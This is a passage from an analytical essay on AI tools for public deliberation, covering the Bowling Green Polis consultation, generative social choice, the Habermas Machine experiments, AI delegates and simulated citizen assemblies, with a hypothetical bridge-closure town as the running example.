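Polis participants can't reply to one another, which makes it harder for anyone to dominate but also means nobody has to answer an objection. The farm families could vote against the ban and post a statement about tractors, but the people who proposed the ban might never see it. Polis produces a map of opinions, so a council that wants residents to exchange reasons still needs to hold a meeting.

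### What happened in Bowling Green

Warren County, Kentucky, has about 150,000 people and expects around 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025, it used Polis to ask people what they wanted for the county and its main city, Bowling Green. The project involved the non-profit behind Polis, Google's Jigsaw unit, and a local consultancy called InnoEngine.

The public report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 responses. The participants submitted 3,940 unique ideas, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. PBS reports that a town hall there usually draws 23 people.

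Even with a million responses, the data on each idea were fairly thin. Participants voted on an average of about 131 ideas each, roughly 3% of the total, and a typical idea received about 260 votes. A group that made up 2% of participants would have cast only about five of those votes.

It is hard to tell who was missing. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, writes that the participants closely mirrored the community and made up roughly 10% of it. The 10% figure fits the city, but participants were only about 5% of the county. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can use the published results to check how well the participants matched the population. Participants also did not all have to be residents, since Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* describes an invitation to adults who "live, work, play or stay" in the wider region.

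Language may have kept some people away, since pupils in the county's schools speak more than 100 languages and PBS describes newcomers who struggle with English. Lukensmeyer describes a related problem in California, where people could post on a state platform in their own language, but the platform didn't translate their comments for others.

Jigsaw's Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote short summaries. Lukensmeyer praises it for picking up local context, such as residents' wish for Bowling Green to have its own identity and not try to become Nashville. The public report marks AI-written text and advises readers to verify its conclusions before using them to make decisions.

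One summary shows why that advice is sensible. Under "Equity & Inclusion", participants submitted 21 ideas about LGBTQ+ support, 18 about accessibility and 18 about economic empowerment. The AI-written summary of the topic mentions accessibility and economic empowerment but not LGBTQ+ support, unless "a welcoming and inclusive community" is meant to cover it. Frequency can't explain the omission, since LGBTQ+ support had more ideas than either of the other two. Readers can still find it because the report also lists every subtopic with a count.

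About 100 local leaders and other volunteers reviewed the results and combined them with their own ideas. They worked in eight groups covering subjects such as housing and public health. InnoEngine then merged their reports with guidance from a steering committee. The resulting document, Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), sets out nine priorities, including lifelong learning, land use and wellness. It went to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April 2026.

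Some popular ideas survived in the plan, including redeveloping the riverfront. The county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, said that idea had received over 80% positive feedback, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. The plan also calls for a larger convention centre and hotel and a stronger presence on Kentucky's bourbon trail. It doesn't give residents' votes alongside these proposals, so a reader can't easily tell which came from the public and which from the volunteers.

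The National Association of Counties' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* (2026) reports that the project won the association's top award for planning. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* adds that the tool saved 28 days of work, and that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. Google sells the service, though, and the survey measured what residents expected. A better test will be whether the county follows the plan, and Lukensmeyer asks how residents will hold county leaders to it.

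### Three different aims

Much of the disagreement about these tools is about what a combined result is for. A council might want to know what the majority thinks, find a statement that most groups can accept, or see a set of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size. In the table, the figures for full closure and an open bridge are the town's existing ones, and the figures for the other two statements are invented.

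| Statement | Centre residents | Commuters | Farm families | Whole town | Group shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the bridge to cars | 80% | 40% | 0% | 54% | 0 |
| Keep it open to everyone | 20% | 60% | 100% | 46% | 0.12 |
| Close it except to permit holders | 50% | 50% | 60% | 51.5% | 0.15 |
| Make the town's streets safer | 95% | 90% | 90% | 92.5% | 0.77 |

A council that wants the majority's view on full closure gets a clear answer that treats every adult equally but leaves out the farm families' views.

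If the council looks for a statement that every group can accept, closure scores zero and the permit does slightly better than the open bridge. The statement about safer streets wins easily because hardly anyone opposes it. Rewarding agreement across groups tends to reward vagueness too, so a council should check whether the winning statement helps it choose. The Habermas Machine also looks for a single widely acceptable statement, but it has participants rank drafts and combines their rankings with the Schulze rule.

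A proportional set doesn't require agreement between groups. It might include two statements in favour of quiet streets, a third about commuting times and a fourth about access to the fields. That makes it useful for briefing a council before a debate, but not for deciding the outcome.

### Generative social choice

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one result, usually by having them vote on a fixed list of options. But in a consultation, nobody knows in advance which statements should be on the list. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to get around this problem.

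Participants first describe their views, for instance in answers to a survey. The researchers then use the language model for two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, it predicts how much a participant would agree with a statement they have never seen. In a generative query, it tries to write a new statement that a chosen group of participants would like as much as possible.

A fixed procedure uses these answers to choose *k* statements for *n* participants. Each statement represents *n*/*k* participants, a number called the quota.

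1. Find the statement that a full quota of people would rate most highly, judging each statement by the least enthusiastic member of its best quota.
2. Add the statement to the set, assign that quota of people to it, and remove them from the pool.
3. Repeat with everyone who remains until there are *k* statements.

The procedure guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some possible statement at, say, 4 out of 5 or higher, then at least one of them is assigned to a statement they personally rate 4 or higher. The same holds for any other rating.

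This is because the whole group was still in the pool when the procedure made the choice that removed its first member. The procedure could have chosen the statement they all rate at 4 or higher, so a full quota, including the member who left, must have rated the statement it chose at least as highly.

The "balanced" requirement prevents a platitude like "make the town's streets safer" from counting as representation for everyone. An older standard, justified representation, requires only that someone in each such group approve of a statement in the set, so one platitude that everyone approves of would satisfy it, whatever the other statements were. Under the balanced version, the platitude can represent only one quota of people, and the remaining statements have to represent everyone else.

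The proof assumes that the language model always predicts people's ratings correctly and always finds the best statement, but real models do neither perfectly. In tests, Fish and colleagues found that their system accurately predicted participants' views on unseen statements and consistently wrote statements with high agreement. A sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also titled *Generative Social Choice*, presents a system called the Proportional Slate Engine and works out guarantees that allow for approximate answers.

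### How many statements?

Suppose everyone in the invented town takes part and the council asks for five statements. Each statement would then stand for 2,400 adults. The farm families include only 1,800 adults, so the procedure doesn't guarantee them a statement, even if they all agree with one another.

The farm families might still get a statement. If centre residents on the same side of the question think alike, and so do commuters, the 4,800 centre residents who favour closure fill two quotas and the 2,520 commuters who oppose it fill a third. That leaves two statements to cover the farm families and 3,000 other people. If 600 of the centre residents who oppose closure would strongly back "nobody should lose the only route to their work", they and the farm families make up a full quota, and the guarantee applies to them. Without those residents, the farm families might get a vaguer statement,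 such as "the council should think again".

With seven statements, the quota falls to about 1,714, and the farm families are large enough on their own.

| Group that shares a view | Adults | Fewest statements that guarantee coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Farm families, all together | 1,800 | 7 |
| Landowning farm families only | 1,560 | 8 |
| Tenant farmers only | 240 | 50 |

Seven statements are enough only if the farm families share a view. If the tenants reject a statement about permits because it favours landowners, the 1,560 landowners are too few to fill a quota on their own, and neither group is guaranteed a statement. The tenants would need a list of 50 statements to be guaranteed one of their own, which is more than most councillors would read.

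The margin for error is also small. With seven statements, the farm families exceed the quota by only about 86 people. If the model wrongly predicts that 5% of them would dislike their own statement, it will count 1,710 supporters instead of 1,800, and the guarantee will no longer apply to them. These errors are most likely for groups with unusual circumstances, whose views general models predict poorly.

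Turnout also matters, because the quota is a share of participants, not of the town. If farm families made up 10% of participants instead of 15%, they would need a list of ten statements to meet the quota. The procedure does not adjust for those who stayed at home.

So the number of statements is a political choice. Asking for five rather than seven could leave out the farm families' objection, and no theorem determines which number is right. The council should choose the number before it sees the results, explain why, and state which groups would be too small for the guarantee to cover. Otherwise, whoever runs the software could pick a number that leaves out an inconvenient objection.

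### Keeping small groups on the record

A council can hear from the tenants without needing 50 statements if it publishes a minority report alongside the summary, as some members of the Snohomish assembly did when they wrote their own environmental recommendations. The council should decide what goes in the minority report by what people stand to lose, not by how many of them there are. For example, it could include any objection that the decision would take away someone's home, livelihood or access to a service. The people who made the objection should write or approve the text, since a model may again summarise it as "questions about how permits would work".

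Each claim in the summary should link to the letters behind it. A councillor who reads that farmers support the permit could then open the letters and find that only landowners had written them. Software should also check that any quoted words appear in the letter, because language models sometimes make up quotations. It also helps to link each letter to the summary, so that a tenant can see which part, if any, covers their own letter.

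Linking a summary to the letters behind it can expose people in a small town. A tenant who complains about a landlord may be easy to identify even without a name, and could lose the lease. The council should ask people before it publishes their letters, and could let a trusted official check sensitive letters and confirm that the summary is accurate.

The summary should also include a count of what it leaves out. The council might report that 310 of the 400 letters fall under the six main themes, 60 gave no reason, and 30 made points that the summary doesn't mention. The council should publish a list of those points, even if each gets only a line.

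Somebody should read the letters marked "no reason given", because Consult applied that label too often. An official can read 60 letters in an afternoon. In a consultation with thousands, a random sample would be enough for a first check. If 5% of the letters with that label did contain a reason, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

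## Using AI to mediate between residents

The people who wrote the 400 letters about the bridge wouldn't learn much about one another from a summary addressed to the council. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that gives its drafts back to participants, who can object before anyone acts on them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with it involving 5,734 people in the UK.

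### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five residents of the invented town use the machine to discuss closing the bridge. They don't talk to one another at any point.

1. Each resident privately writes between 10 and 200 words giving an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each resident would rank the candidates, given what that resident wrote.
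4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process to produce several winning statements.
5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each resident privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine writes and selects new statements in the light of the critiques, and the residents rank those too.
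8. The residents say whether they prefer the initial statement or the winning revision.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The residents only see drafts that have won a simulated election based on the smaller model's predictions of their preferences. If the model wrongly predicts a farmer's preferences from the farmer's paragraph, the draft that the farmer would have liked best may never reach the group.

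### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Schulze method compares the options in pairs. If one option beats all the others, it wins. The difficulty comes when the results form a cycle, as they did when the town ranked an open bridge, a permit scheme and full closure:

| Winner | Loser | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Open bridge | Permit | 9,000 to 3,000 |
| Permit | Full closure | 8,520 to 3,480 |
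| Full closure | Open bridge | 6,480 to 5,520 |

The method compares options by chains of wins, and each chain is only as strong as its weakest win. The open bridge beats the permit, which beats full closure, and this chain has a strength of 8,520. Full closure beats the open bridge directly, but with a strength of only 6,480, so the open bridge ranks higher. The open bridge also ranks above the permit, by 9,000 to 6,480, and wins overall.

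With three options in a cycle, this means ignoring the narrowest win. It is a reasonable way to break the cycle, but 54% of the town would still rather close the bridge than leave it open.

The Schulze method suits a language model because models often write several nearly identical drafts. If the 6,480 supporters of closure split evenly between two such drafts, each would get 3,240 first choices, and a draft for keeping the bridge open would win an ordinary vote with 5,520. Under the Schulze method, each closure draft would still beat the open-bridge draft by 6,480 to 5,520.

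### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statements. In each round, the others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and rated them higher in quality. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

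Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, although the article's opening summary reports higher "perceived fairness" for the machine. Those two measures matter more to the farm families than the 56% does. The human mediators were also amateurs, so we can learn little from the comparison about how the machine would do against a professional.

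The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might just like whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revisions ignored the critiques. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

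A group can become less divided because a minority gave way. In the rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority gained members 29% to 32% of the time and the minority gained members 20% to 26% of the time. In a group where four centre residents wanted the bridge closed and a farmer didn't, the group's score would rise by 40 points if the farmer gave in.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much the minority influenced the wording. They used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from agreeing to disagreeing with the proposal. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average and had 29% of the influence on the initial statements. After the critiques, their influence rose to 36%. But this only measures which way a statement leans, so a revised statement could lean further towards keeping the bridge open and still not mention that the bridge is the farm families'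 only route.

A minority also needs at least one member in a group to have any influence there. If the town formed groups of five at random, 44% of them would include no one from a farm family and 90% would include no tenant farmer.

The final experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population in traits such as age, ethnicity and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that assemblies usually include. Agreement within groups rose again. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, and support for easing asylum policy went from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts.

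Most of the other participants came from an online recruitment platform, but a later account, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), describes all 5,734 people as a representative sample.

These results come from an old system, which Tessler and colleagues built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. They found that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they had only given instructions, and they expected a larger model with the same special training to do better still. Today's models write much better than either, but the main objections to the machine aren't about how well it writes.

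### Approval without conversation

Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) objects that participants act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, and always alone. Nobody has to defend a view to someone who disagrees. A centre resident could approve a sentence about farm access without having to tell the farmer why they think quiet streets matter more.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) points out that high approval may mean participants absorbed one another's reasons and reached common ground, or it may mean the machine found wording that everyone could tolerate. The ratings fit both explanations, so Flechtner calls the result "underdetermined" rather than wrong. One way to distinguish them would be to survey participants about the considerations as well as the options, before and after the mediation, and test for meta-consensus.

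In 75 more groups in the 2024 experiments, people read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, and agreement didn't rise. It did rise among people who saw the machine's statements. Perhaps the machine explained people's reasons better than they had themselves, but it's also possible that its agreeable wording moved people when the reasons hadn't.

Palomo Hernández also argues that the design forces agreement, because the process always ends with a statement and can't end with the discovery that two positions are irreconcilable. On this reading, the developers misunderstood Habermas, who thought people must be open to agreement to argue honestly, not that every argument should end in agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar criticism by Volpe.

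Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". For example, the five residents could all approve a statement that they want fewer accidents but disagree about whether the farms should bear the cost. The machine can produce such a statement, but will select it only if it predicts that people will rank that statement above the more harmonious ones.

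Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine defines fairness as maximising total satisfaction. This criticism better fits the 2022 version, which could average people's predicted levels of agreement. The 2024 version counts their predicted rankings instead.

Residents who write their opinions alone also lose most of the human contact. A critique in Communications of the ACM argues that friction and emotional reactions help people understand one another's values. Tessler and colleagues accept that participants may miss nonverbal cues and the chance to build relationships. But a confident speaker can't dominate, and a tenant can criticise the permit scheme without a landlord watching. I expect the lost contact to matter more for people who have to go on living next to each other than it did for strangers recruited online.

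In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) argue more broadly that treating technology as the fix distracts from whether small assemblies are desirable in the first place, and sidelines mass politics and collective organisations. In the invented town, a farmers' association could campaign, bargain and threaten to unseat councillors, which five people typing separately can't do.

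### Does vague wording win approval?

An AI system designed to win approval might write many ambiguous sentences, such as "make the town's streets safer". In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether ambiguity attracts support.

They measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a policy means in practice. Suppose a statement says that "people with a genuine need" may drive across the bridge. Raters would judge whether that covers a tenant's cousin delivering seed. If *x* is their average judgement, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes), the case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*). The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.36 if 90% say yes, and 1 if the raters split evenly. The policy's overall score is the average across many cases.

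In two large public discussions, Dong and colleagues found no relationship between how ambiguous a statement was and how broadly it was supported, although they had expected ambiguity to help. Ambiguity seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. The evidence is preliminary, since language models did the rating and the researchers had compared their scores with real people's in only one policy area. Bakker, who co-led the Habermas Machine study, is a co-author.

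A particular statement can still be vague, even if vagueness doesn't help in general. A convener could give the five residents a few cases like the seed delivery and ask what their agreed statement implies in each case. If they disagree, they have settled less than their approval suggests.

### The developers' answer

Fishkin describes a three-way conflict between broad participation, political equality and serious deliberation. An election can include everyone equally but involves little discussion, while an assembly has plenty of discussion among very few people. The Habermas Machine's developers consider whether AI could ease this conflict in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026).

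On equality, they acknowledge that the 2024 machine avoided exact duplicates among its candidate drafts but did nothing else to make them cover the range of opinion. The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. A convener could also change the voting rule to give minorities more weight.

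They warn that simply feeding more people's opinions into the machine might produce short, bland statements, so they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

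Combining statements in layers would make it easier to see where an objection was dropped, but wouldn't necessarily preserve it. With random seating, about 18 of the 100 tables would include a tenant farmer. Even if all 18 kept the tenant's objection in their statements, fewer than two of the ten statements entering a typical cluster would mention it.

The developers say their original design did not address the quality of participants' information. They suggest that AI could answer participants' factual questions or help them express their views, and that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts. They say most of this still needs testing.

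People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The participants were reacting to descriptions and hadn't seen what such a system produces, but a council that advertised an AI mediator might lose some residents before the discussion began.

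### Letting people hear the other side

Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system to help the losing side accept a decision. Like some other newer systems, it doesn't try to write a consensus statement for people. An AI interviewer talks to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. A language model then predicts how strongly each person supports a proposal, and the system displays everyone on a chart. Users can click on a person to hear recorded excerpts of that person describing relevant experiences.

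In a randomised experiment, 181 Americans gave an interview, explored the chart, did both or did neither. They all voted on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then learned that each decision had gone against them. Among people who hadn't given an interview, seeing the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It had no meaningful effect on support for the policies.

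The chart raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. This is worrying for a town, where the people who lose a decision are often the ones who put the most effort into it.

The researchers had also fixed the outcomes in advance and chosen which people appeared on the chart to match them. Participants who saw the chart became more trusting, while one who never saw it suspected that the process was "rigged". The experiment shows that hearing from others can increase trust, but people may trust a process that doesn't deserve it. A council that used such a chart would need to let outsiders check that it included everyone.

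*Agora* uses similar recordings, from 90 people living in the US, to teach people how to find consensus. Users draft a policy, see how much support a language model predicts it would get from the interviewees, and revise it. In a trial with 44 students, one group could also listen to the interviewees explain their views, while the other students saw only the spread of predicted support.

Both groups ended up with predicted support of about 70% to 75%. The students who could hear the voices reported understanding other people's perspectives better, averaging 5.60 against 4.72. The clearest difference between the groups' policies was that theirs were more likely to acknowledge opposing views, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One student without the voices described adding words to "mask the meaning" of a policy, but the two groups' policies were about equally specific.

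This gives some support to Flechtner's worry, because two groups reached the same level of approval with different amounts of engagement. The study is small, and the approval levels were predictions rather than votes. Neither system's users talked with the people they heard. One of Fulay and colleagues' participants said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story".

### AI in the room in Deschutes County

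An assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, kept people talking face to face and used AI to help them follow the discussion. Healthy Democracy's *Deschutes Civic Assembly on Youth Homelessness* reports that the assembly brought together 30 residents in autumn 2024. The organisers posted more than 12,500 invitations and gave another 200 to social service agencies for people without a permanent address. A board of young people who had experienced homelessness helped design the process.

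Members heard from experts and people with lived experience of the issue, and discussed it in small groups. The AI recorded these discussions and looked for patterns. Members also received AI summaries of other groups' discussions, which is useful when nobody can sit in every group. They then wrote, debated and voted on the recommendations themselves.

Healthy Democracy reports both 22 and 23 as the number of recommendations with at least 75% support. The top one, a programme to help 18-year-olds leaving foster care, had 95%. The county and the city of Bend both promised to review the recommendations and respond publicly.

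Healthy Democracy names outside evaluators from Cal Poly Humboldt and OSU-Cascades, but its account includes no findings from them about the AI. The high levels of agreement can't show what the AI contributed, because the assembly also had expert panels, skilled facilitators and several days of conversation. Evaluators would need to check the summaries against the recordings and ask members whether anything they learned from a summary changed what they said or proposed.

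### What a convener has to decide

Anyone planning to use an AI mediator should first decide what the group needs to produce. If the five residents have to sign a joint letter, a consensus statement makes sense. If the council will make the decision, it may learn more from a map of the disagreement, like those Polis produces, or from a proportional set of statements. *Habermolt* treats the two approaches as complementary. A convener can use both, perhaps starting with the map so that people know what a consensus statement would have to address.

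The convener should also allow for a lack of consensus. One simple way is to add "we do not agree on a statement" to the options that participants rank. The Schulze method can handle this like any other option, and if it wins, the group reports its disagreement instead of a statement.

In the machine's standard procedure, participants can criticise a statement but can't edit it, and the machine writes every option they rank. A convener could let residents submit their own drafts to the same vote. A human facilitator might also tidy up the winning text, but even a small edit can matter. Changing "must keep a usable route" to "should consider access" would take away most of what the farmer had won. The facilitator should show participants every change and let them vote again on any that alter the meaning.

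Finally, objections need to remain visible after the revision. The machine uses critiques to improve its statement, but a reader of the final version can't tell what the critics said or whether the revision satisfied them. The convener could ask each critic whether the new statement answers the objection. If a critic says no, the convener should, with the critic's permission, send the council the objection in the critic's own words, along with the statement and the name of the official who has to reply.

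## Letting AI agents deliberate in residents' place

A tenant farmer in the invented town may have no time at harvest to write opinions and criticise drafts for an AI mediator. An AI delegate would do this on the farmer's behalf. In a simulated assembly, AI agents would hold the whole discussion without any residents, and the council would treat the result as a forecast of what a real public would conclude.

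The farmer can at least read what a delegate wrote and object to it. The members of a simulated assembly are invented, so nobody can do this for them, and the only way to check the assembly is to compare it with real people.

### What a delegate has to get right

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that the obvious test of a delegate, whether it writes what the farmer would have written, is both too strict and too lenient. The test is too strict because a delegate can phrase an objection differently from the farmer without affecting the outcome, and too lenient because small errors can build up over several rounds as the delegate responds to drafts that its own earlier comments helped to shape.

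Jarrett and colleagues judge a delegate by the result. The group should reach the outcome it would have reached with the person present, or one that the participants would value equally. In principle, you would run the decision once with the real people and once with delegates, estimate how much each participant would value the two outcomes, and take the difference. A smaller difference means a better delegate, and Jarrett and colleagues use the largest difference across all the decision procedures under consideration.

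Whether the test catches an error depends on the range of voting procedures it covers. Suppose delegates vote on the bridge for all 1,800 members of the farm families, and every delegate wrongly votes for closure. Closure now passes by 8,280 to 3,720 instead of 6,480 to 5,520. Under simple majority rule the outcome is the same, so the delegates would pass the test despite getting all 1,800 votes wrong. If closure needed two-thirds of the vote, or 8,000 votes, the test would catch the error, because closure would pass when it should have failed. Even then, the test wouldn't detect that the minutes now show the farm families supporting the loss of their own road.

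### Training delegates to write critiques

To test whether a model could meet this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used records from the Habermas Machine experiments, covering 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. People wrote their own opinions, the machine drafted a group statement, and the delegate took over only the next step, writing the person's critique of the draft.

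The researchers fine-tuned two versions of the Chinchilla model, one about 30 times larger than the other, and tested them on 462 people whose records they had kept out of training. Each delegate saw the person's opinion on the question, along with their opinions and critiques from other discussions. Delegates given only the current opinion and demographic details did much worse. Adding demographic details to the opinions and critiques from other discussions barely improved the results.

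One participant agreed with taxing great wealth but feared that a severe tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger AI delegate raised this objection. The smaller one instead wrote that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", so the objection would have been missing from the discussion.

When critiques from the trained delegates replaced those of one member or the whole group, predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. It fell significantly when the critiques came from untrained models. However, another AI model made these predictions, and no participants rated the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues accept that endorsement by the people represented would be the strongest test.

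They also found that replacing a single person's critique changed the final statement only modestly, even when the delegate was poor. They think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A delegate for the only tenant farmer in a group might therefore score well even if its critique is poor, because the mediator would have ignored the tenant's own critique too. To find out whether the delegate had represented the tenant accurately, a council would have to read the delegate's critique.

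Jarrett and colleagues propose their delegates as a way to test decision procedures before people use them, not as substitutes for human accountability. Other researchers have concentrated on predicting what individuals would choose. Gudiño-Rosero's models did this for pairs of Brazilian policy proposals. Park and colleagues used interviews to build agents representing 1,000 people, and *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) cites that work as evidence that much richer personal information improves predictions of someone's survey answers. Neither Gudiño-Rosero's project nor Park's gave its agents a continuing role in real discussions.

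### Delegates on a public website

*Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name where AI agents do all the deliberating on people's behalf. When the paper was written, the site had 159 agents, which had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a written memory.
2. At intervals the user has chosen, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it judges its memory sufficient. Users can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews them about the topic first.
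3. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the candidate group statements, and can add a statement of its own if it finds an important position missing.
4. The Schulze method picks a winner from the rankings, and the site recalculates the result whenever anything changes.
5. The user can correct the memory, the opinion or the ranking at any time. A weekly email points out the action that another AI model considers most likely to have misrepresented them.

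Step 2 lets the user be absent, but the delegate can also make mistakes there unnoticed. Suppose the tenant's agent has information that its user grows barley, distrusts the council and wants lower taxes. It might reasonably treat this as enough to join a discussion about the bridge, and then support farm permits, as it would expect a farmer to. It would have no information that the user rents the land unless the subject had come up.

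*Habermolt* gives some evidence that agents fill such gaps with their own assumptions. Software compared the meanings of opinions within each discussion, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on other systems produced opinions that were just as similar, at 0.747, so the cause probably wasn't one particular model. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive either.

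Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users weren't randomly assigned to interviews, so people with unusual views may have been more eager to be interviewed. Varied opinions can also be inaccurate. Still, the result suggests the easy precaution of having the agent ask its user about the bridge before saying anything about it.

The site relies on users to catch mistakes, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. A council running such a system could find out by asking a random sample of users to read their agent's last few contributions and mark anything they disagreed with.

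When a user corrects the agent's memory, the correction also affects only later discussions, and the agent's earlier opinions stay as they were. If the tenant's agent had already backed permits in five related discussions, the tenant would have to find and fix all five. The site also can't distinguish "my agent got this wrong" from "I have changed my mind", although only the first calls for correcting the old opinions.

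The winning group statements also gave policymakers little to act on. Two AI judges rated how readily a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Across ten discussions, the group statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other, while statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. *Habermolt* concludes that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific enough to act on. The evidence for this is shaky, because the judges disagreed about whether the specific statements represented people. One judge preferred the specific statements to an ordinary AI summary 26% of the time, and the other did 87% of the time. The comparison didn't involve the users, who could have settled the question.

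Even if a delegate did all this perfectly, its user would still miss the discussion. The farmer and the centre residents who want quieter streets wouldn't hear each other's reasons. Users might change their minds after reading the winning statement, but *Habermolt* has no way to measure whether they do.

### Do simulated residents hold the public's opinions?

A simulated assembly has to get its members' opinions from a model and a description of each member. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works before testing the discussion. They had six models answer eight policy questions as 640 detailed Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared the answers with those from two national surveys.

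The main model, GPT-6-sol, was off by 31 percentage points on average. The other five were off by between 23 and 31. Some of the main model's errors looked like this:

| Preferred policy | Personas | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Tougher environmental penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Flexible work for parents before higher leave payments | 100% | 61% |
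| Tax breaks for families before cash support | 11% | 56% |

The personas' disagreements also didn't match those of real people. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the main model was right about which group was more supportive 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties, which is about as well as chance would do. On three questions with eight or nine options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second preferences nearly half the time, compared with 4% to 8% of the time for real people matched in the same way.

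Personas with basic demographics reduced the error, but adding more detail didn't reduce it further. The average error was 41 points with no persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 with a full life story. The results were similar for American personas, and when the models received the original questionnaire. In the invented town, a page of biography for each of 40 simulated residents might make the assembly more convincing to the council without making it resemble the town more closely.

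### Agents that change their minds alone

An assembly of agents that starts with the wrong opinions might still show how discussion changes opinions. Jang and colleagues put agents in groups of six, three on each side, and had each agent speak once in each of three rounds. The agents read everything the others had written, responded to one another's points and gave reasons. The debate appeared lively, with between 35% and 50% of the agents changing sides.

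The researchers then ran the same groups again, but let each agent see only its own earlier contributions, so it could not respond to the others. The results were nearly the same. On a question about housing support, for example, an average of 5.70 of the main model's six agents favoured easier loans after a debate, and 5.55 did when they could not see each other's contributions. In five of the six models, the average difference across all questions was less than half an agent per group.

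Other agents did have some influence. Individual groups differed slightly more between the two versions than between repeated runs of the solitary one, mostly on the question that had divided the personas from the start. But the arguments didn't cause most of the movement, even though a council that watched the debate would naturally suppose they did.

How often agents switched sides also depended on a line in the instructions. If the researchers reminded each agent at the start which side it supported, the main model's agents almost never switched. Without the reminder, about half did. The person who writes the prompt can therefore make the simulated residents open-minded or stubborn, and readers can't tell from the transcript which is closer to the real town. AI judges rated debates in which no agent switched at least as highly for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as debates in which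 many did.

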